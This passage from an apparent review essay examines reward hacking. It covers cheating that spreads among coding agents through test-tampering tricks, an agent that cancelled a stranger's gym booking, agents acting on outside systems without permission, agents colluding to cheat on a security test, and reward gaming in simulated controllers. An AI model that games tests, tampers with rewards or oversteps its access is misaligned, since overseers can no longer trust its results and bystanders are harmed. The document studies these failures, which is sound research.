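The timing may explain part of the contrast, because their warning came before the idea did. The incentives also differ, since cheating gets an agent's work accepted while adopting a cause gets it nothing.

### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid's largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. Every network included one planted agent that cheated in each round and 64 planted agents that submitted correct code. On the first of two problems, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 per cent when they posted warnings. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest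 2 per cent.

Copies of one model can behave alike without imitating each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a software project in which 30 agents started at the same time and 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. This similarity could explain why many agents cheat in the same round with an empty file. It doesn't easily explain why cheating in Vaid's networks followed the links between neighbours, since agents without a cheating neighbour ran on the same model.

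Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had. One cause may be seeing honest work fail. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing the failed code of six honest teammates, compared with none of those that saw an empty file.

The cheat did not spread on the second problem, where all 3,055 agents, about a third of those in the experiment, followed the rule. The evidence for spread through large networks therefore comes from a single programming problem. Two problems are too few to identify why some cheats spread, but the result shows that one cheater is not always enough to make a cheat spread.

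### A cheat learned in training

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) began with agents that had learned to cheat during training. They trained small open models on invented documents about software testing, then rewarded them for passing tests that a program could fool. Two of the resulting agents served as sources: one built on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which mostly added a settings file that made failed tests appear as passes, and one built on Gemma 3 12B, which mostly shut down the test program before it could record a failure. Both tricks are reward tampering, whereas writing a program to fit a faulty test, as in Vaid's experiments, is reward gaming.

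Fourteen other models then attempted new problems after reading 3, 5 or 10 of a source's programs. These programs were written for different problems, and the prompt presented them as teammates' work that had passed the automatic grader. Hu and colleagues counted a program as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak tests and failed a stricter check. The table gives the percentage of hacks for seven of the models after they had read ten programs. The last column covers only problems where the model's first attempt had failed. The model then saw the test results and tried again for up to eight rounds.

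| Model | Settings file | Early shutdown | Settings file, after a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7 | 19.1 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 14.7 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 15.6 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 12.1 | 44.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 24.9 |

GPT-5.5 seems not to pick up cheating from other agents until its own program fails. Six of the seven models not shown stayed below 1 per cent in the first two columns, which may reflect a lack of skill as much as good behaviour. The settings file probably spread better than the early shutdown because it looks like an ordinary part of a test setup that a programmer might reuse.

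On these first attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the most and GPT-5.5 hardly copied at all, while in Vaid's experiments the OpenAI models copied and Claude Opus 5.5 did not. The two studies did not test any of the same models for copying, so they do not directly contradict each other, and Opus 5 already copied far less than Opus 4.7. Vaid's agents also had an explicit rule against cheating but no honest way to pass, whereas Hu and colleagues' agents had no such rule and could pass honestly. A model that strictly obeys explicit rules but otherwise follows its team's habits would look safe in Vaid's experiments and unsafe in Hu and colleagues'.

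Their main experiment cannot show whether models copied the hacks because they had learned the method or because cheating seemed to be permitted, since every program was presented as having passed. A later test suggests that approval affects how models judge hacks as well as whether they copy them. Hu and colleagues had models review submissions, and most of the reviewers accepted more hacks when told that all the tests had passed.

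### When a cheat dies out

A cheat can outlive its source. Hu and colleagues built chains in which each new agent reads k passing programs written by the previous one. Suppose that a small fraction x of those programs are hacks. The new agent then sees one with a probability of about kx. Let θ be the probability that it produces a hack after seeing one, and let u be the probability that it passes without a hack when it has seen none. The fraction of hacks among its own passing programs will be about Rx, where

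R = kθ/u.

A rare cheat becomes more common along the chain if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. For an agent that reads five programs and copies a hack one time in ten, R is about 0.6 on easy tasks, where it passes honestly 80 per cent of the time, and 2 on hard tasks, where it passes honestly 25 per cent of the time. The agent is equally likely to copy a hack in both cases, but on easy tasks its honest passes crowd out the hacks.

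The measured chains roughly followed this pattern. Across the full set of problems, honest passes generally diluted the hacks. On hard problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an estimated R of 3.4 (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 6.3) when the hacked programs contained comments justifying the trick, and below 1 without them. These comments became more frequent and more persuasive as the early-shutdown trick passed from agent to agent. When the researchers mixed enough correct solutions into the chains, the hacks disappeared by the third agent in all three chains.

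Adding a reviewer between agents multiplies R by the ratio of the reviewer's acceptance rate for hacks to its acceptance rate for other passing programs. To bring an R of 3.4 below 1, the reviewer would have to accept hacks less than 29 per cent as often as other passing programs. Most reviewers in the experiments blocked most hacks, but the strictest also rejected some genuine solutions.

The formula may also explain why cheating spread so readily in Vaid's teams. No honest program could pass the faulty test, so u was close to zero and an accepted cheat had almost no other accepted work to compete with. In most real projects some honest work passes, so a cheat should spread more slowly there, if it spreads at all.

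### From planted cheats to working teams

Vaid planted the cheat in most experiments, and Hu and colleagues trained their sources in conditions that favoured hacking, so neither study measures how often a first cheat arises in ordinary work. Vaid's 7 per cent cheating rate for agents working alone applies only to problems with a faulty test. At that rate, a team of 16 would have a 69 per cent chance of containing at least one cheater if the agents acted independently. But copies of one model do not act independently, so the cheats would probably be concentrated in fewer teams.

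Cheating can start without an experimenter's help. Greenblatt (2026) reports that during the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unapproved message board to help each other cheat on a security test.

Vaid, like Hu and colleagues, used only programming problems with automatic tests. Code is unusually easy to copy, and a test result is an unusually clear signal of approval. Agents that write reports or negotiate prices may have less to imitate. Heating controllers do not usually read each other's programs, so faults may spread between physical devices in other ways.

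Vaid also leaves open whether deleting a rejected cheat from the shared file would stop others from copying it. If method matters as much as these results suggest, deleting the cheat should work better than labeling it as rejected, because a label leaves the working code visible.

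## Reports from systems in use

Reports from people who use agents at work are the most direct evidence that AI systems misbehave outside the laboratory. In most experiments on cheating agents, researchers planted the flaw and little depended on the result, whereas people at work run into flaws that nobody planted and can lose files, money or customers.

User reports are poor evidence of how often these problems occur. Someone who posts a complaint online has usually not counted the attempts in which nothing went wrong, compared one condition with another or kept logs of what each agent did, as an experimenter would.

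### A collection of complaints

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a public collection from Reward Hacking in the Wild, contains 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. The reports come from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults, and from the discussion sites Hacker News and LessWrong. A language model labelled each report with one or more kinds of misbehaviour. The collectors also gathered posts from X and records from the AI Incident Database, but left both out of the published figures because of restrictions on reuse. The figures also exclude anything with a confidence score below 0.9.

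The table shows the six most common labels and two rarer ones related to reward hacking. The shares of all the labels add up to more than 100 per cent because a report can have more than one label.

| Label | Share of reports (%) | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 43.4 | 1,566 |
| Other misalignment | 43.1 | 1,555 |
| Destructive actions | 17.2 | 622 |
| Sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) | 9.1 | 328 |
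| Unauthorised access | 6.6 | 237 |
| Reward hacking | 6.0 | 217 |
| Metric spoofing | 2.4 | 87 |
| Test tampering | 1.2 | 45 |

The 6.0 per cent figure uses a narrow definition of "reward hacking". An agent that fakes a metric or alters a test also scores well while failing at its task, but those behaviours have separate labels. Including them would raise the share to 9.7 per cent, or less if some reports have more than one of the three labels.

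The collectors' essay about the data, also called *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, uses the term far more broadly, describing the whole collection as examples of reward hacking. It argues that agents were rewarded in training more for finishing tasks than for respecting limits, so an agent that overrides a permission to finish a job is still pursuing what it was rewarded for. That may well be true of some cases, but a user's complaint doesn't show how the model was trained, and an agent can also delete the wrong folder by mistake. A claim that thousands of users have reported reward hacking therefore depends on accepting the essay's theory of the cause.

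Most of the reported incidents did little damage. In the collection, 40.7 per cent are rated negligible, 38.1 per cent minor (a recoverable loss), 17.1 per cent significant (hard to recover from) and 3.4 per cent severe (irreversible or critical harm). The remaining 0.7 per cent have no usable rating. If most of the 121 severe reports are accurate, there are enough of them to take seriously.

### Why these shares are not rates

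The 6.0 per cent is a share of complaints, so it does not measure how often agents hack their rewards. Nobody knows how many uneventful sessions there were. The 3,607 reports would amount to one per 277 sessions if users ran a million sessions in the period, and one per 277,000 if they ran a billion.

The shares do not even show which kinds of misbehaviour are most common, because users notice some kinds more easily than others. Suppose that one in ten people who lose files to an agent posts about it, but only one in a thousand people whose agent games a test does. The 622 reports of destructive actions would then represent about 6,200 events, and the 217 reports of reward hacking about 217,000. These rates are invented, but the bias probably runs in this direction, because a missing folder is easier to notice than a gamed test, which looks like a success.

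The site also plots the monthly mix of severity from January 2025 to June 2026, but a growing share of severe reports could simply mean that people had stopped posting about small annoyances. Human programmers also delete the wrong files and write code that only appears to work, and the collection has no control group for comparing how often they and AI systems do so on the same tasks.

The site describes its contents as "Reports, not verified events". A high confidence score is a reason to trust that the label fits what the user wrote, but it is not evidence that the user's account is correct. The reports also come mainly from people who post on programming and AI forums. Someone with a misbehaving heating controller is more likely to call the manufacturer, so the collection is of little use for judging physical devices.

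Researchers can avoid some of these problems by grading transcripts of agents' work instead of waiting for complaints. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* does this with a detailed rubric. One kind of misbehaviour it covers is overselling, in which an agent leads a reasonable user to believe that the work is more complete or better checked than the transcript supports, whether or not the agent meant to mislead. Graders can find failures that the user never noticed, and a random sample of transcripts would also let researchers estimate how often failures occur. The estimate would still apply only to the users whose transcripts the researchers could obtain.

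### A place on a waiting list

In August 2026 ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster, reported that a man named Andrew had asked an AI agent to book him into a gym class. Willison (2026) identifies the agent as OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on a user's behalf, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, the class had sold out, and the agent found a flaw in the booking system that let it book classes months beyond the normal limit.

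Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. According to the ABC report quoted in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026), the agent replied that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent said it had tested this by cancelling the place of the person who was first in line, which moved Andrew up to third. Andrew asked the agent to reverse the cancellation, but it could not, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*.

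The cancellation harmed a stranger, who lost first place in the queue. Andrew moved up one place, as did the two people still ahead of him.

Newspapers, blogs, a government agency and at least one incident database repeated the ABC's story, so anyone counting reports would count this one event many times. The retellings differ on how far beyond the limit the agent booked. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* gives several weeks rather than months. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reproduces part of Andrew's exchange with the agent, which supports his account. Engadget reports that neither Anthropic nor the developer of the booking software had responded to requests for comment.

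The database entry, OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), comes from a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's information as its official view. Estimating incident rates from the monitor's totals would be no easier than from the user reports, because the monitor includes only events that news outlets have covered. Editors choose surprising stories, so incidents like an agent jumping a queue may go unreported once they become familiar.

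### Did the agent fail?

A system exploits itself when its own optimisation finds a flaw, its measured score stays the same or rises, and it performs its intended function less well. The gym agent meets the first condition because it found the flaw itself while searching for a way to move Andrew up the list. Nobody gave it a numerical score, but Andrew's place in the queue can serve as one, and that place improved from fourth to third.

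The third condition is hard to apply here because Andrew wanted to get into a class and the agent brought him closer to that. ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, nevertheless treats the case as an example of specification gaming, an older name for much the same thing as reward gaming. It does so because the agent achieved the task in "an unintended way that the user didn't explicitly approve".

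This point has some merit. People who hire an assistant expect it not to wrong strangers on their behalf, and Andrew's attempt to reverse the cancellation suggests that he expected the same. But he had asked about moving to the top of a queue, which would mean passing the people already in it. The agent's method was worse than his request, but the request already set his interests against theirs. A heating controller that kept one flat warm by closing the neighbours' valves would raise the same difficulty, because its owner might have no complaint.

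The case therefore fits the test poorly, because the agent clearly harmed somebody else but it is doubtful whether it defeated its own purpose. For the gym, whose booking system no longer kept a fair queue, this was an attack from outside, even though no person had planned it.

The agent lost some of its user's confidence. Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, called the episode a warning to use the agent responsibly. ASD went further and advised individuals to restrict agents to low-risk tasks and not to give them broad access. An agent that gets results by exploiting flaws may therefore be given fewer tasks.

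### When developers stop their own systems

Such consequences have been greater after larger incidents. In 2026, agents being tested at AI laboratories and test institutes acted on outside systems without permission while pursuing a test score. OpenAI paused or restricted its own models several times in response.

OpenAI had already paused access to one model, trained for long tasks, after it failed in new ways during limited use by staff. Tests before deployment had missed these failures, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published in July 2026. In one example, each of the model's steps looked acceptable by itself, but the sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. OpenAI concluded that such a model can learn the blind spots of an approval system and work around them.

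After the Hugging Face incident that same month, OpenAI barred its most advanced models from research runs where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run and many smaller jobs were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays". It estimated that monitoring a model added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run it.

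A further pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It came after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Monitoring software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a central control that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If the monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. The dates of the pause come from *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 about OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November.

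OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is much of what makes an agent useful, but here it also contributed to the delay.

"A threat to itself" can also mean a threat to a system's continued operation, and these pauses are the best evidence of such a threat. Exploitation can lead the people in charge to switch a system off, even if its hardware and code are undamaged. The pauses also stopped runs in which no agent had misbehaved, so one agent's exploit can interrupt many others.

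This evidence also has limits. OpenAI said it slowed down in August because of both the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that Astra might be capable enough at cyberattacks to reach the highest risk category in the company's safety framework. A model can reach that category without having exploited anything. The pauses were also partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

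Outsiders also depend heavily on what the laboratories choose to disclose. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the company's new internal process for reporting such incidents. 日本時事新聞 reports that any employee can propose an incident for publication, and that an internal safety group settles disagreements among staff. A laboratory with such a process may publish more incidents than a rival whose agents behave worse.

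Accounts of the September pause differ. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI decided to halt training hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI later said that the pause began five days earlier and gave a different cause. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report published by KSL, dates the research model's internet access to 2 September. Condon also mentions a claim by the AI evaluator Transluce, which OpenAI had not confirmed, that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to break into an Education Department website.

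OpenAI told Condon's news agency that it expected to "hit pause" again. A system is paused in this way only if somebody notices what it has done. When agents enter another organisation's systems, the victims may complain and investigators can read the logs. But a controller that heats only the hall may go unnoticed, because it breaks no rule and sets off no alarm.

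## Simulations and tests of learned control in connected devices

A controller that heats only the hall is usually part of a network. Sensors measure the temperature, and small motors open and close the radiator valves. A hub connects these devices over the internet to a cloud service, which stores the readings and may retrain the controller's policy. *Towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) in the Internet of Things (IoT)* (Dou, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes similar arrangements for fitness trackers, security cameras and cars. Factories often add small computers close to the machines, because a reply from the cloud can arrive too late. An AI agent may now direct these devices. When the owner asks for a warm bedroom by seven, for example, a language model decides which commands to send.

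Such a network can defeat its own purpose in several ways. A controller can alter the measurement used to score it, and two devices with sensible goals can counteract each other. A policy that works well can fail when another agent behaves unusually, or many copies of it can fail at the same time.

### A thermostat in every room

A reward that counts the bedrooms as well as the hall would seem to fix the heating controller. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) uses such a reward for a home with eight zones:

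r = −ωλ_E P − (1 − ω)λ_T Σ c(Tᵢ).

Here P is the power the system draws, and c(Tᵢ) is how many degrees zone i is outside the range of 20 to 26°C. The sum runs over all eight zones. The weight ω sets how much energy matters relative to comfort, and the two λs put energy and comfort on a common scale.

Because the reward sums the deviations, the controller can trade one room against another. A single bedroom at 16°C adds four degrees to the total, as much as all eight zones at 19.5°C. If that bedroom is badly insulated, the best policy under this reward may be to leave it cold, even though every sensor is accurate and every room counts. Squaring the deviations would help, because the cold bedroom would then add 16 and the eight cool rooms only 2 combined. This is only a calculation, but it suggests that extra sensors alone don't make the score reflect the comfort of each person in the building.

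*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control, states that an agent maximises its reward "exactly as written" and that weights chosen for one building may not suit another.

### Simulated robots, roads and insulin pumps

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built faults into the sensors of simulated robots to see whether the robots would learn to exploit them. A four-legged robot received a false bonus when it hit the ground hard while moving forwards, imitating a motion sensor pushed past its range. A running robot received one when its front end dipped at high speed, as if its camera had misjudged its motion. With ordinary training, the robots learned to exploit both faults, and their true performance suffered.

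Both faults required some speed, so random movement rarely triggered them. A robot had to run fairly well before it could discover them, and a test of an early version would probably have missed them. Because the researchers planted the faults, the results can't show how often real sensors have faults that a robot could exploit.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine flawed training scores in four simulators, covering road traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a video game. Five of the nine produced policies that did badly by the true measure. In four of those five, the poor results appeared suddenly once the policy's neural network passed a certain size.

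One of the four was an early version of the blocked slip road that Laidlaw and colleagues later studied. Small networks let a self-driving car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, which can score better because it keeps the average speed higher. In a hypothetical case, 20 cars travel at 100 km/h and slow to 90 when a car joins them at the same speed, so the average is 90 km/h. If the car stays stationary on the slip road, the average across all 21 cars is 20 × 100 ÷ 21, or about 95 km/h.

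Because the change is sudden, a manufacturer could test a small policy for months, then update its devices to a larger one that scores higher, with no warning that the larger one would behave differently. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector they tested did little better than chance on at least one task.

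Two studies found reward hacking in the insulin simulator, using opposite goals. Pan and colleagues rewarded a simulated pump for lowering the patient's health risk, but took the true goal to be low cost, as it might be for somebody who struggles to pay for treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much more insulin that the patient's total bill rose. Laidlaw and colleagues made good health the true goal and trained on a score that put too much weight on the price of insulin, which lowered the true reward from about −72,600 to −599,000. The second result is far more alarming, but both count as reward hacking by their researchers' definitions. As with the hotel's chilled-water valve, the judgment depends on whose goal is used as the standard.

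### Crashing the grid to stop the penalties

*Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) warns that a mostly negative reward could teach an agent controlling a power grid to cause a blackout early. If each step of a simulation subtracts one point and a blackout ends the run, an agent that keeps the grid running for 100 steps scores −100, while one that causes a blackout at step three scores −3.

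The paper presents this as a risk and avoids it with a reward that is positive in most situations. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) uses a similar solution. Its reward is zero during a blackout and C − c otherwise, where c is the cost of running the grid and C is the much higher cost of a blackout. Keeping the grid running therefore scores better than a blackout as long as c stays below C.

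The simulation stops counting penalties when a blackout ends the run, even though most of the harm to a real city would come after that point. A controller trained this way would make the same mistake of treating a blackout as the end of the penalties when it ran a real power grid, which does not reset.

### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

The best evidence from physical hardware comes from a laboratory test of a robot arm. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) instructed the robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Its reward came from Robometer, a learned model that estimates from camera images whether the robot has followed the instruction. Robometer gave high scores to attempts that opened the upper drawer instead.

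The researchers trained the policies in simulation and then ran them on the real arm without further training. For comparison, they trained a second group of policies on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened. They trained a third group on a corrected Robometer score. For this score, a program redrew the images of each attempt before Robometer judged them, putting every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place. The table gives the results of 120 real attempts under each condition.

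| Training | Opened the middle drawer (%) | Failed and opened the wrong drawer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer's score | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Simulator's record | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Corrected Robometer score | 18.3 | 10.8 |

Training on Robometer's score nearly tripled the wrong-drawer failures. The gap between that policy and the one trained on the simulator's record was 14.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 25, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

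Success also rose, so an engineer who checked only whether the robot was improving would have missed the problem. Checking Robometer's overall accuracy would not have helped much either. In simulation, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure about 85 per cent of the time, but most of those failures were easy to recognise because the robot had achieved very little. When the failure was a wrong drawer, the figure was 54 per cent, hardly better than chance.

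Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises a policy for moving far from its starting point. In the ideal case, each kind of outcome changes its share according to

new share ∝ old share × e^(score/β),

where β is larger when the penalty is stronger. An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores better than the outcomes it can replace, even when it isn't the best one available. Before training, the simulated robot succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts, opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent and failed in some other way in the remaining 68.7 per cent. Suppose training halves the weight of those other failures and leaves the rest alone. The shares become 26 per cent successes and 21 per cent wrong drawers. The measured shares after training were 27 and 25 per cent.

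The researchers tested this rule in a second simulated task, where the robot had to stack a particular cube and a decoy stood nearby. They predicted that training would increase wrong stacks in one of three arrangements. The rate rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two. These successful predictions make the explanation much more convincing than the drawer results alone.

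Whether the drawer robot exploited itself depends on how much a wrong drawer matters. In the real trials, training on Robometer's score added 8 successes and 19 wrong drawers. The robot has therefore become more useful if a wrong drawer does less than about 0.42 times as much harm as a success does good, which may be true in a kitchen but is unlikely to be true of a medicine cabinet.

### Devices that cancel each other out

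A network can also fail when each controller works sensibly on its own. Suppose a room has a heater set to 22°C and an air conditioner, from another manufacturer, set to 20°C. Each device adds or removes one kilowatt of heat for each degree between the room's temperature and the device's setting. If no heat passes through the walls, the room settles at 21°C, with the heater adding a kilowatt and the air conditioner removing it.

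Now suppose that both controllers learn, and that each earns more reward the closer the room is to its own target. The heater can raise the room to 21.3°C by responding twice as strongly. The air conditioner can then do the same, returning the room to 21°C, with each device now moving two kilowatts. Another round would raise that to four kilowatts each. The room ends up no closer to either target, and the household pays for a growing amount of heating and cooling that cancels out.

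Fixed rules in a smart home can clash in much the same way. An owner might have one rule that turns on the heater below 21°C and another that opens a window above 20°C, so both apply between 20°C and 21°C. Because fixed rules don't search for anything, this is an ordinary design fault that doesn't grow. The learning devices come closer to self-exploitation, if we treat the pair as one system. Their own optimisation led them to escalate, their scores ended where they began, and the service became more expensive. Penalising each controller for energy use would limit the escalation, but it wouldn't settle what temperature the room should be.

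Devices can also compete without opposing each other. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* uses drones that extend a communication network as a running example. Suppose that two drones each earn reward for the number of phones they serve, and that 600 phones are in a town square and 200 in a suburb. If both hover over the square, they serve 300 phones each. A drone that left for the suburb would serve only 200 and earn less reward, so both stay and the suburb has no service. If the drones were rewarded for the total number of phones served, one of them would go to the suburb.

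Road traffic offers some experimental evidence on shared space, though only from simulation. Pan and colleagues describe a city that monitors speeds only on its motorways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. They tested a related score, which counted speeds only near the point where traffic merged, and it was one of the four that led to a sudden fall in the true reward. The harm fell on road users outside the measured area. Similarly, a flat's heating system might score well by drawing warm air from the stairwell.

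One way to prevent such conflicts is to rank the goals. "From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control" describes a learned controller for an air-handling unit whose reward depends only on how far the room is from 22°C. A separate program overrides any command that would push carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million, so the controller can't improve its temperature score by exceeding that limit. The result so far comes from a simulated building, and the method works because a single designer decided which goal comes first. Nobody has that authority over a heater and an air conditioner from rival companies, unless the owner or a shared standard provides it.

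Devices may also share a computer. Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues (2026) point out in *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* that one AI model can use so much of a machine's capacity that other models on it fail. Two policies that control devices in different rooms could therefore still interfere with each other through a shared hub.

### Bystanders on the road

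The adversaries in the Go and penalty experiments were direct opponents. On a road, most of the vehicles a car must drive among have nothing to do with its task. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such bystanders could make a trained car fail. The experiments used Highway-env, a driving simulator, and kept the trained cars' policies fixed. The bystanders had no control over the simulator.

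The bystanders cut the trained cars' success rate by 80 per cent on a motorway and by 40 per cent at an intersection. In the strategy game StarCraft II, similar neutral agents reduced the winning rate of trained teams by 87 to 96 per cent on four maps. Adding more neutral agents or giving the victims a harder task made failure more likely.

As in the penalty game, the attack exploited a weakness already present in the victims' policies. Unusual behavior that arises by chance should do less damage than behavior trained to exploit such a weakness, just as random restrictions did less harm than targeted ones in Kujur's poker games. But unusual behavior is common on roads and in homes. A delivery robot could put a car into a situation its training never covered just by waiting in an unusual place. Peng and colleagues' results are a reason to test for this, but they don't show how often it happens.

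### Copies that fail together

Manufacturers often put the same policy into every unit they sell. This doesn't change the average number of failures, but it can change how many happen at once. Suppose that each of N controllers fails on a given day with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between the failures of any two. The standard deviation of the number that fail is

√(Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)).

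When each of 1,000 controllers fails on one day in 100, about 10 fail on an average day. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 3, and 50 failures in one day would be extremely unlikely. With a correlation of only 0.1 between failures, the standard deviation is about 32, and a repair service that can handle 20 calls a day will sometimes get far more than that.

Learned controllers can also cause a failure together when none of them is faulty. In building control, the reward typically includes the cost of energy at a tariff that varies with the time of day. Suppose that 10,000 flats each have a two-kilowatt heater that needs to run for one hour during an eight-hour night. If their running times are spread evenly, the heaters draw 2.5 megawatts. If every controller learns to wait for the cheapest hour, they draw 20 megawatts together, and a local network built for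 10 megawatts will cut out and leave all the flats cold. Each controller's choice is sensible given the price, but the network fails because they all make the same one. A test of a single flat would not reveal this problem.

These examples are calculations, but some experiments suggest that learned systems do fail in the same way. In Luo and colleagues' main simulated experiment, all five policies trained on Robometer's score opened the wrong drawer more often after training, as did all three trained on a second reward model's score. The training runs were separate but started from the same policy. Identical copies should behave at least as similarly, and buying from two manufacturers may offer little protection if both started with the same model or used similar reward models. Copies of one model running as software agents have also made the same choices without communicating.

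A single update can repair every copy of a shared policy, but it can also spread a new fault just as quickly.

### Physical harm, long lives and narrow commands

Mistakes by AI systems that control devices can be more serious because they happen in the physical world. If a coding agent cheats on a test and leaves behind a bad program, somebody can usually restore the old one, but restoring a backup can't undo a change in a patient's blood sugar. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, note that the failures of robots and vehicles can lead directly to physical harm.

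Repairs also take longer. Chigullapally and colleagues report that updating industrial equipment often requires stopping a production line, so operators delay or skip updates. Dou and colleagues add that connected devices often end up in long-lived infrastructure while the conditions around them change. A new appliance can give an old controller new ways to raise its score, as the fan heater did.

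A controller is also more likely to meet rare situations over a long period of service. Suppose a controller misbehaves in a situation that arises once in a million five-minute steps. A 30-day test covers 8,640 steps and has less than a 1 per cent chance of including it. Over 15 years, the chance is about 79 per cent.

Most devices can do very little. A radiator valve can open, close or stop in between, but it can't edit its own reward or search the internet for an answer key. Pan and colleagues found some evidence that coarser controls leave less room for exploitation. When they let simulated cars choose their acceleration more precisely, the score stayed about the same but the true reward fell.

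A short list of commands doesn't guarantee safety, however, because a sequence of them can still push the system a long way. The policy in the pandemic simulator could only tighten restrictions, loosen them or leave them alone each day, yet it found a strategy that scored well and ignored the political cost. An insulin pump chooses a single number every five minutes, but Laidlaw and colleagues show that small differences in that number can add up. A pump that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step drove the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising the pump for unusual doses didn't improve on the reference policy's true reward of −72,600, but penalising it for reaching unusual states as well raised the reward to −47,600.

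A language-model agent weakens this protection further, because its owner may connect it to every device in the home. Sometimes an agent fails to cause harm only because it makes basic errors. Simulated household agents failed at harmful tasks until memories of harmless work helped them format their output correctly.

Physical limits are more dependable. A boiler with a mechanical cut-out can't overheat the water whatever its controller has learned, and a heavy building cools slowly enough for somebody to notice. The search for exploits is also slower on physical equipment. The adversarial goalkeeper that learned to win by falling over trained for 20 million steps. A heating controller that takes one step every five minutes would need about 190 years to take that many.

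Engineers avoid that delay by training in simulators, so a device can arrive with exploits it has already learned. Luo and colleagues' robot arm learned to open the wrong drawer in simulation, then did the same in the laboratory. The exploits to worry about are those that, like this one, work equally well in both settings. Others would not work outside the simulator. In the video game that Pan and colleagues studied, some agents kept their plane safe by finding a bug that froze it in place, which no real aircraft could do. If a policy relied on such a bug, its failure in reality would probably be obvious enough for engineers to catch early.

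### A field trial where the service held up

The failures described so far happened in simulators or in a laboratory, except for that of the robot vacuum that learned to drive backwards. Field tests in commercial cooling, by contrast, had good results. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes live experiments at two sites that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane Technologies, a building management systems provider. A learned controller reduced energy use by about 9 per cent at one site and 13 per cent at the other.

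*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the 9 per cent came from a university campus and the 13 per cent from a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In tests on the working plant, the learned controller met the comfort limits about as often as Trane's existing one. The score therefore rose without a measured loss of service, which is the result designers hope for and is consistent with the theorems about hackable rewards.

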